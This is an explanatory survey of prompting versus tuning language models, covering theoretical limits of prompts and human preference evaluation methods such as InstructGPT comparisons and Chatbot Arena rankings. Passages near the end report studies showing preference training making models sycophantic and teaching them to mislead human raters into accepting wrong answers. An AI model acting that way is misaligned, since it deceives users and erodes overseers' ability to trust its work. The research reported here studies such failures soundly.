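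Petrov and colleagues tested the limits of prompting with prefix-tuning, which supplies trained vectors at every layer of the network. Any text prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix of this kind, so neither can do anything that prefix-tuning can't. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Training all the model's weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task, while training only a prefix gave 0%, because the prefix couldn't change the head's learned pattern of attending to the smallest digits first.

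A prefix worked well when the model had already learned the skill. Another small model had been trained on four tasks in equal shares: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. Without a prefix, nothing indicated which task to perform, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one trained vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

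A deeper, 40-layer model could also combine tasks. A prefix of 12 vectors taught it to sort the digits and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. A prefix of the same length got only 1% on a counting task, in which the model had to replace each digit with the number of times it appeared. Counting isn't hard for a transformer. In a 4-layer model with the same pretraining, LoRA reached 92% on this task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters got 0%, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the failure.

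### Attention in deeper models

The result about ratios is exact, but it applies only within one layer. The prefix shifts the first layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, so the attention scores there can change. Petrov and colleagues showed that, for two attention layers with nothing in between, the new score for a pair of tokens contains the old score, scaled down, plus terms that each involve the content of only one of the two tokens. A prefix can therefore make a certain kind of token more prominent in the second layer, but unlike weight training, it can't change the rule for how two tokens match each other.

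Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that the fixed ratios don't explain why prefix-tuning does badly on modern language models. They compared final-layer attention with and without a trained prefix, leaving out attention on the prefix itself, and found that the pattern over the user's text had clearly changed. Their heatmaps cover only one example from each of two datasets, which is thin evidence, but a broader comparison also supports their argument. Prefix-tuning with 32 vectors changed the internal vectors of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model more than LoRA did, leaving a similarity to the original of 0.824 against 0.998 for LoRA, where 1 means identical. Yet prefix-tuning scored lower when the models had to learn a six-option test about dates from one example per option, with 52.0% against 61.4% for LoRA on Qwen2.5 and 21.3% against 67.4% on a Llama 2 model.

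This counts against using the one-layer result as a general explanation of what prompts can't do, though it doesn't contradict the derivation, which already allows for changes in later layers. Wang and colleagues attribute the limits of prompts to the other half of the same equation. If a₀ is large, the prefix outweighs the user's text, and if a₀ is small, the prefix has little effect. A prefix of fixed length can't avoid both problems for inputs of every length.

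### Soft prompts and text prompts

Soft prompts can make a model produce many more different responses than text prompts of the same length. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a one-token prompt can lead to at most V different responses if the model always picks the most probable next token. A soft prompt can be any vector, so even a single vector has infinitely many possible values. Petrov and colleagues proved that there is a transformer for which one vector can produce any response of a given length. The advantage is larger when the response has to depend on what the user writes. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. The three possible one-token prompts can select at most three of these assignments, while for some transformers a single vector can select any of them.

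The proof uses a specially built transformer in which the vector is a lookup table containing all the answers. Real models don't use vectors this way, but soft prompts still give more control over them than text prompts do. LLaMA-7B gave 24,426 different completions when each of its 32,000 tokens was used as a one-token prompt, while a partial search over vectors found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens.

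*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved a stronger result of the same type. For any chosen accuracy, there is a single transformer that can imitate any sequence-to-sequence function that doesn't change too abruptly, given the right soft prompt. The transformer in effect contains a numbered list of functions, and the prompt gives the number. The paper also proved that, for a given single-layer transformer, there are simple datasets it can't reproduce with a soft prompt of any length. So whether soft prompts can produce every such function depends on the model.

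The coin networks also show that soft prompts, unlike text, can act directly on a network's activations. A soft prompt made an untrained transformer, with random weights, predict the mixture of two coins almost optimally. The prompt can't have worked as Bayesian evidence, because an untrained network has no tasks to choose between. The effect faded quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used for tuning, and was very small in the LSTM. Although soft prompts are more flexible than text, they still couldn't make the transformer pretrained on all coins predict the mixture optimally.

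### A system prompt that can run any program

These limits seem hard to reconcile with other work finding that a language model with a suitable prompt can compute anything a computer can. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves this for a Llama 4 model that anyone can download.

Their proof uses a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program written on its tape. They translated one into a lag system, which works on a string of symbols. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "AB gives D", the string ABC becomes BCD. The lag system for the universal machine has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, all but 14 of which add a single symbol.

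The system prompt contains the complete set of rules. At each step, software gives the model this prompt and the next two symbols of the string, then adds the response to the end of the string and moves along by one symbol. An automated search produced the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. With the final version, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly. This finite test is enough for a proof because no other case ever arises, however long the program runs. Lewandowski and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds so that the same input always gives the same output.

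The universality result is narrower than the claim that a prompt can make the model do anything. The model only looks up entries from a table in its context. The string can grow without limit, and most of it lies outside that context at any one time. To make this system play chess, someone would have to write a chess program and encode it in the string, as with any other computer. Universality also does not supply missing information, so if the string contains no dictionary of a language, no program can recover one from it.

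Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result with untrained networks. Instead of using a system prompt, they trained two small networks, one to encode the 249 symbols as inputs and one to decode the outputs, and left the main network's random weights unchanged. This worked for all 30 random starts of each of three types of network, once the main network was large enough. But the trained encoder and decoder must have done much of the computation, so the result is little evidence of what an ordinary text prompt could do with an untrained network.

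They conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, but doesn't give the model its power to compute. In these terms, instruction tuning moves the work of finding the prompt from the user to the developer.

### How hard it is to find the best prompt

Programmability matters because searching for a prompt can be extremely hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies text prompts, also called hard prompts because they consist of whole tokens. The paper considers a fixed transformer and a list of questions with desired answers. The same prompt goes before every question, and it succeeds if the average loss on the answers is below a chosen level. The prompt's length is limited to a polynomial in the length of the longest answer, for example five times its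 square.

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, even with only one question and answer. Finding the best prompt is therefore NP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but no known method finds such a prompt quickly in every case.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a prompt. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to make each of a set of variables true or false so that every condition in a list is met. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Yu and colleagues built a transformer with one token for each variable and one for each condition. A variable counts as true or false depending on the share of the prompt its token takes up. The desired answer lists the condition tokens, and the transformer gives each one a high enough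 probability only if the prompt's values meet that condition. A fast way to find prompts for every transformer would therefore also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

This result concerns the worst case, a transformer designed to be difficult. It doesn't show that good prompts for Llama or Claude are hard to find. The theorem is about finding the best prompt, but people and search programs usually stop at one that beats the alternatives they tried. Lewandowski and colleagues' search found a prompt that met 1,857 conditions at once, with a model that could already follow written rules.

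A prompt that works on a set of examples is also not guaranteed to work on new ones. Yu and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed for such a guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a prompt of up to 100 tokens, their bound requires about 850,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the rate on the examples. This bound is very cautious, and practical searches use far fewer examples. The proportion is more useful than the number because it suggests that a long prompt chosen on a few examples is more likely to fit quirks of those examples.

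### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues also proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer, however it is designed, can produce every possible set of answers through changes to a polynomial-length text prompt alone. Two questions are enough for this limit to apply. Specifying long, patternless answers takes a long prompt, but as the prompt gets longer, the two questions make up less of the text and the model's responses to them become more alike. A transformer designed around the questions can avoid this if the answers have a maximum length.

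Short prompts have other limits. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, though it may still strongly affect the opening. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁶⁰ answers of twenty, so most answers have no prompt of their own.

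When a prompt is very long, a model assigns almost the same probability to a given answer whichever question follows the prompt, as long as the questions have the same length and the same last token. Yu and colleagues describe this as the prompt dominating the answer. They also proved that some transformers avoid this problem when the prompt's length grows in proportion to the answer's.

The equation for one attention layer illustrates these results. If every token received equal attention, a 20-token question would get half the attention after a 20-token prompt and 1% after a 1,980-token prompt. But real attention is very unequal. A token whose score is 10 higher than the rest gets as much weight as about 22,000 of them together. Under the theorems, a long enough prompt will dominate any given transformer, but for a good model the required length could be far beyond any prompt in use. Claude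 Opus 4, for example, answered short questions despite its long system prompt.

Yu and colleagues added a small experiment with 90 competition maths problems. The short prompt asked for a strict proof, step by step. The medium one was a hint for the particular problem, about a tenth as long as the answer. The long one contained all 90 hints. The table shows how many problems each model solved at the first attempt:

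| Model | No prompt | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The experiment is weaker evidence about prompt length than it seems, because the medium prompt gave away part of the solution. Yu and colleagues condensed each hint from the answer to the problem, so no user without the answer could have written it. The long prompt contained the same hint among 89 irrelevant ones. Models solved fewer problems with the long prompt than with the medium one, which shows that they sometimes picked the wrong hint. They still solved many more than with no prompt, so the long prompt hadn't obscured the question. The short prompt didn't help models solve more problems, but it tended to move their first mistake later in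 the answer, as the theory predicts.

### Existence, length and findability

These results are compatible because they concern different questions: whether a suitable prompt exists, whether it is reasonably short, and whether anyone can find it.

Lewandowski and colleagues' proof guarantees that Llama 4 can multiply two 50-digit numbers without error, given their system prompt and the right starting string. The string would have to contain a multiplication program as well as the digits, and the model would have to answer a great many times, two symbols at a time. Such a program is easy to find because people have long known how to multiply. The proof also guarantees a prompt for judging which of two poems is better, but only if some program can do this, and it doesn't show how to find that program.

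The one-layer attention result doesn't rule this out, because multiplying this way requires no new skill. For each response, the model only has to look up a pair of symbols in a table. The loop then combines many lookups into a computation that the model couldn't do in one pass. Petrov and colleagues' sorting model had no such loop and hadn't learned to follow a table of rules.

The length results don't rule it out either. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, the model's input contains the whole prompt, the question and the answer so far. In the lag system, the input contains only a fixed system prompt and two symbols at a time, so their shares of the input stay the same however long the computation runs. Yu and colleagues give a similar reason why their results are consistent with earlier universality proofs, which used soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose.

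The Bayesian account leads to the same distinction. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor whose pretraining covers every process that a computer could simulate. This predictor has no fixed limit like that of the coin networks. Given enough samples from the mixture of two coins, arranged in longer and longer blocks, it would predict the mixture to any desired accuracy. But this prompt must get longer as the required accuracy increases, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a short prompt could achieve the same accuracy.

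## How do human raters compare prompted and tuned models?

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct response. If a prompted base model and a tuned one both give sensible advice about removing red wine from a wool jumper, no program can check which response is better. Researchers usually compare them by showing both responses to people and counting how often they prefer each one.

### The rating procedure

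In a blind paired comparison, a rater reads a request and two responses labelled A and B, then picks the better one. Software hides which model wrote each response and shuffles the order, so that a model's reputation or place on the screen doesn't affect the choice. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, medical evaluators compared GPT-4o with two specialised models in this way. The evaluators worked for the specialised models' developer, so the blinding was important.

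The main alternative to choosing between two responses is to score each one separately, often from 1 to 7. Scores show whether a response is good, not just whether it beat the other one. But one rater's 5 may be another's 6. Choosing between two responses avoids this problem and takes less mental effort.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and it depends on how researchers count ties. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, let raters choose A, B, "tie" or "both fail". One model won 51.3% of judgements and its rival won 14.4%. Excluding the remaining third, which were "tie" or "both fail", would have raised the first model's win rate to 78%.

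Win rates usually come with a 95% margin of error. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, it is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error near 50% is about 10 percentage points for 100 comparisons, 4 for 500 and 2 for 2,000. It covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for raters or requests that differ from those in actual use. Three people's judgments of the same pair aren't independent, so Sencar and colleagues took a majority vote on each pair before testing for significance.

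The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters make the same choice. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so many studies report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree on 75% of two-way choices, kappa is 0.5. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. The raters in *PresenceBench* (2026) scored 0.959 on a related measure when they judged whether responses were correct, but only 0.551 when they chose the better of two. Some researchers also check whether raters agree with themselves. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), each annotator judged 120 prompts and six repeats.

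### The InstructGPT comparison

The best-known human comparison of prompting and tuning is OpenAI's 2022 test of InstructGPT. The raters were mainly the 40 or so contractors who had supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured how well they recognised sensitive text and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

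The test set contained about 3,200 prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. For each prompt, a contractor scored every response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts. The contractor then ranked the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. Contractors had written instructions to usually treat being truthful and harmless as more important than being helpful. In borderline cases, they were to pick the response they would rather get from a customer assistant. In the training data, helpfulness had come first.

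The comparison included GPT-3 in two forms. Plain GPT-3 received only the customer's prompt, while prompted GPT-3 received the same text after a fixed few-shot prefix meant to make it follow instructions. To find the prefix, two of the paper's authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes. The reward model scored GPT-3's responses with each prefix on a separate set of prompts, and one of Almeida's scored highest.

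The largest InstructGPT model had these win rates in the final test, against rivals that also had 175 billion parameters:

| Rival | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the winning prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' examples | 73.4 ± 2% |

The prefix helped a good deal, but most raters still preferred the tuned model. On the 1–7 scale, the models tuned on FLAN and T0 only matched prompted GPT-3 on these customers' requests, even though the prefix took about an hour to write and the tuning used nearly a million academic examples.

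Tuning also made up for a large difference in size. Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Ouyang and colleagues report that this held even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix.

The yes-or-no answers may partly explain the preference. In tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only information from the prompt, contractors found invented details in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also more often kept to explicit limits, such as a set number of paragraphs.

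### How much of the gap did the prefix close?

The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough answer. It treats the log-odds that one model beats another as the difference between their strengths. Ouyang and colleagues did not do the calculation below.

InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 = log(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

InstructGPT's lead over prompted GPT-3 = log(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90

The prefix therefore reduced the lead by 0.83, or about 48%. Given the margins of error in both win rates, the reduction could be from about 35% to 60%. A lead of 0.83 would mean prompted GPT-3 beats plain GPT-3 in about 70% of direct comparisons.

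This assumes that preferences are transitive and, more strongly, that the leads add up. The assumption can be checked against other results from the same test. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which is a lead of 1.01. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which puts it 0.86 behind. Adding the two gives InstructGPT a lead of 1.87 over the FLAN model and a predicted win rate of 87%, but the actual rate was 78%. For T0, the predicted rate is 88% and the actual rate was 79%.

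The order of the models is consistent, but the direct leads are about a third smaller than the sums. This may be because raters sometimes misread a request or choose carelessly, which pulls high win rates towards 50% more than moderate ones. If this also lowered the 85% win rate against plain GPT-3, the prefix closed somewhat more than half of the gap. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

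### Was the comparison fair?

Most of the test prompts came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so they tended to be plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these were written as documents to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that broke off after Alfred and Theo. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than in the first test.

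This second test may be the better evidence about prompting. The prefix was the same for every task, from stories to classification, whereas these customers wrote each prompt for a task of their own. But most of them were probably not expert prompt writers, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't add the prefix to the customers' prompts.

The search for a prefix was also short. Two people spent an hour each and produced four candidates, while contractors wrote or ranked responses to tens of thousands of prompts for the tuning. Choosing the prefix with the reward model favoured prompted GPT-3 a little, since that model predicts the contractors' preferences, but InstructGPT's training used the same scores on 256,000 responses. The 71% result was against a decent prompt, and a longer search might have found a better one.

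Another weakness is that the raters weren't the users, so they had to guess what the users wanted. The intent was unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Raters could see whether a story had a frog in it, for example, but not whether it suited the user's purpose.

The person talking to a model and the person assessing the conversation can want different things from it. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), a comparison of AI tutors, teachers who role-played as students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal at helping them reach their learning goals. Experts who independently assessed the conversations ranked Gemini first. One teacher remarked that a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o. The role-playing teachers were not real students, however.

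InstructGPT might also have learned the preferences of the particular contractors who then judged it. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters from the same agencies who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The result therefore probably didn't depend on a few people's quirks, but it could still reflect a bias in OpenAI's instructions or in the kind of worker these agencies supply.

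The original contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons and the new group on 77.3 ± 1.3%. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Such agreement rates are not unusual. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people choosing A, B or a tie approached 80% on 300 samples.

Agreement between raters also limits how high a win rate can go. Suppose one response in every pair is better, and each rater independently spots it with the same probability. Two raters would agree 72.6% of the time if each was right 84% of the time, so even a model that was better in every pair would win only 84%. InstructGPT's win rate against plain GPT-3 is about that high, at 85%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and those involving plain GPT-3 were probably easier than most, so 84% isn't a strict limit. Still, a win rate of 85% doesn't mean that GPT-3's response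 was better in the other 15% of pairs.

### Other studies with human raters

Few later studies have asked people to compare a prompted model directly with a tuned one. Many researchers now use an LLM judge instead, as *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) does to compare models before and after fine-tuning. When people do take part, they often only check the automatic results. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 150 pairs. For *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten graduate students compared the results of two prompts on 20 examples. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 150 pairs and 22 with 20, so checks of this size can detect only large differences.

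Not all the automatic results favour tuning. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), two LLM judges rated systems that turn structured data into sentences. They found unfaithful content in 12% to 23% of outputs from two fine-tuned models and in 2% to 10% of outputs from four prompted ones. However, both fine-tuned models belong to the T5 family, so the choice of model may matter as much as the method. The study's ranking, made without human raters, also conflicts with older metrics that compare outputs with reference texts. Those metrics mostly rank a fine-tuned T5 first.

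#### A prompt against training on that prompt

Anthropic ran an early test shortly before OpenAI published its own. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. They also used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. Crowdworkers brought their own tasks, saw two responses at each turn and chose one. The software slowed the faster model to match the other so that raters couldn't identify the models by speed.

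Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons across all pairs of models. Raters preferred the prompted models to the distilled ones about 53% of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence that distillation made the models slightly worse. But the raters also saw little difference between models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers didn't believe that these models were equally capable, and attributed the result to the raters' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. The raters could easily have missed differences between the prompted and distilled models too.

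#### A long prompt against more training

The most informative later study concerns models that were already tuned. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing (MFA) programmes on how well they could write short passages in the style of well-known authors.

In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same long prompt as the writers, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and an outline of the passage. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, then gave each copy a short instruction and an outline. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages blind, and no writer judged their own.

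Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. Their ratio of 8.16 for fine-tuned AI divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. As every pair has one winner, these odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, which corresponds to a win rate of 74%. Converting all the ratios in this way gives the AI's win rates against human writers:

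| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning raised the win rate in every row and shifted the trained writers' preference from the human passages to the AI ones. The AI's win rate for quality rose for 24 of the 30 authors, and the median change across all 30 was a gain of 13 points.

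The readers never compared prompted AI with fine-tuned AI directly. Combining the trained writers' win rates for quality, as in the Bradley–Terry calculation above, would give the fine-tuned model a 79% win rate against the prompted models, but the same method gave a figure nine points too high for FLAN and T0. The prompted condition covered three models and 50 authors, while fine-tuning covered one model and 30 authors. All the models date from 2024, so a long prompt may do better with current models.

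General readers hardly agreed about the quality of the prompted passages (kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers). With so many readers, even a weak shared preference shows up clearly in the average, so the average is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

#### Models with different tuning

Extra training doesn't always make a difference that people notice. Google tuned LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model, for teaching. *LearnLM* (2024) reports that education experts role-played as learners and rated their preferences between models on a seven-point scale. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

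But a small amount of well-chosen data can have a clear effect. Sencar and colleagues wanted a model to answer in line with a framework of Islamic ethics, and added about 2,800 expert-curated examples to a training set of 2.94 million. These examples produced the 51.3% to 14.4% lead described earlier. Adding preference data gave a smaller lead of 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant.

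The three raters had written the test questions and led the teams that curated the data, so they knew what the training was meant to achieve. They still often disagreed on individual questions (overall kappa 0.142), but all three favoured the model with the new examples overall.

Raters can prefer different models depending on how the question is worded. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) ran a small comparison of poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 and several tuned versions. Judges found the base model's poems the most original in every case, while tuning seemed to make the poems more pleasant but less original.

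#### Measuring an effect on the user

Researchers can also measure how a response affects people instead of asking whether they like it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models try to change people's political opinions in experiments with 76,977 participants. They measured participants' agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale and compared it with a control group's. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and a prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

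The effect of training depended on the method. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points for two Llama models, which was not significant. A reward model trained to predict changes of opinion added 2.3 points, the same as the better prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as post-training, but the reward model only selected the best of at least 12 responses at each turn and did not change the language model's weights. The reward model added 0.6 points for commercial models, which had already been extensively tuned. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

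## How far can preference ratings be trusted?

A win rate counts how often raters choose a model's responses, but it doesn't record their reasons, and errors they overlook don't affect it. Few raters will test advice on removing wine from a wool jumper, so the advice can win because it is friendly and neatly laid out. Random mistakes by raters would only pull win rates towards 50%, but many mistakes favour the same kind of response, and both prompting and tuning can make a model write more responses of that kind.

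### What raters reward and what they miss

Long responses tend to beat short ones, but it is hard to say how much of this is bias. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tuned a Llama 2 model on the 1,000 longest of the 52,000 examples in a public dataset called Alpaca. Human raters preferred it to the same model tuned on all 52,000 in 71.0% of 425 comparisons, despite instructions to ignore length. It also wrote longer responses, so length alone could explain this result. A second test, with GPT-4 as the judge, suggests that length was not the only cause. It compared the model tuned on the longest examples with one tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-picked examples. The two wrote responses of similar length, and the first won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%.

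A longer response often contains more information, which is a real merit. In controlled experiments, Hu et al. (2025, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*) found that length influences LLM judges through the amount of information a response contains.

*From Lists to Emojis* documents a bias toward lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also shows that a reward model can learn a significant formatting bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased.

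A confident tone also improves a response's ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more or less assertively, and found that raters underestimated the rate of factual errors in assertive text. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views, and sometimes chose a well-written flattering response over a correct one.

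A model can also answer a nonsensical question as if it made sense. BullshitBench, a 2026 test from Arena, consists of questions that have no valid answer because their premises are nonsense. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. A rater who hadn't spotted the false premise could easily prefer a confident, detailed answer over an objection.

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers generated with deliberate defects. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring factual accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models' ratings more accurate but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. Perhaps the crowd workers didn't know the facts, in which case a separate accuracy score wouldn't help.

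Preference training can make people's ratings less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text and its solutions to programming problems, with a few minutes for each. Preference training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

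### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-known ranking by human preference is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before then count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

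The visitors judge responses to their own requests, so they don't have to guess what someone else wanted, as InstructGPT's raters had to. But nobody selects or trains them, and they can vote without reading carefully.

A raw win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and puts the strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

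P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, leaving ties aside.

### Taking style out of the score

In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that style was the reason and added it to the formula. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes:

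log[ P / (1 − P) ] = s(A) − s(B) + γ × d

d = (length of A's response − length of B's) / (sum of the two lengths)

Here s is a model's strength, and γ measures how much voters favour the longer response. The variable d is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two responses, so a 20-token difference gives d = 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens.

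As an invented example, suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 60% of the time, and the wordy model's responses are 600 tokens long while the terse model's are 200. The wordy model's log-odds of winning are 0.41, and d is 0.5. If γ is 1, length adds 0.5 to those log-odds. At equal length they would be −0.09, so the wordy model would win about 48% of the time.

The votes determine γ. Each model's responses vary in length from one request to the next, and if the longer response tends to win no matter which model wrote it, the calculation attributes those wins to length. If two models' response lengths always had the same ratio, the votes between them couldn't separate the effect of length from the difference in the models' strength.

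Li and colleagues also included the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the formula, but length had by far the largest effect. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the features its ranking corrects for. A language model sorted responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them. These percentages don't adjust for which models use which tone, but a positive tone still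 had a strong effect in the full calculation, which adjusts for this. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

This evidence is all observational. Working through a problem step by step can make a response both longer and more accurate, and correcting for length will then remove some of the credit for accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. The corrected score is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, but comparing it with the uncorrected score is useful. If a tuned model's lead over a prompted one disappears at equal length, asking for fuller answers in the prompt might have achieved much the same result.

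### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Style correction doesn't help if companies compete on unequal terms. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Their main criticism was that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before Llama 4's release.

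They also found that companies with closed models got most of the data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, the 112% relative gain that the paper became known for. Arena had also silently withdrawn 205 of the 243 models from voting, though its official list of retired models had only 47.

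Arena replied that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It rejected the suggestion that private testing could add 100 points to a score, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 prompts and an LLM judge, so the 112% gain wasn't measured in human votes.

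Arena's and the paper's figures for the share of open models are closer than they appear. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the paper of reporting 8.8%, but that figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper's shares for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%.

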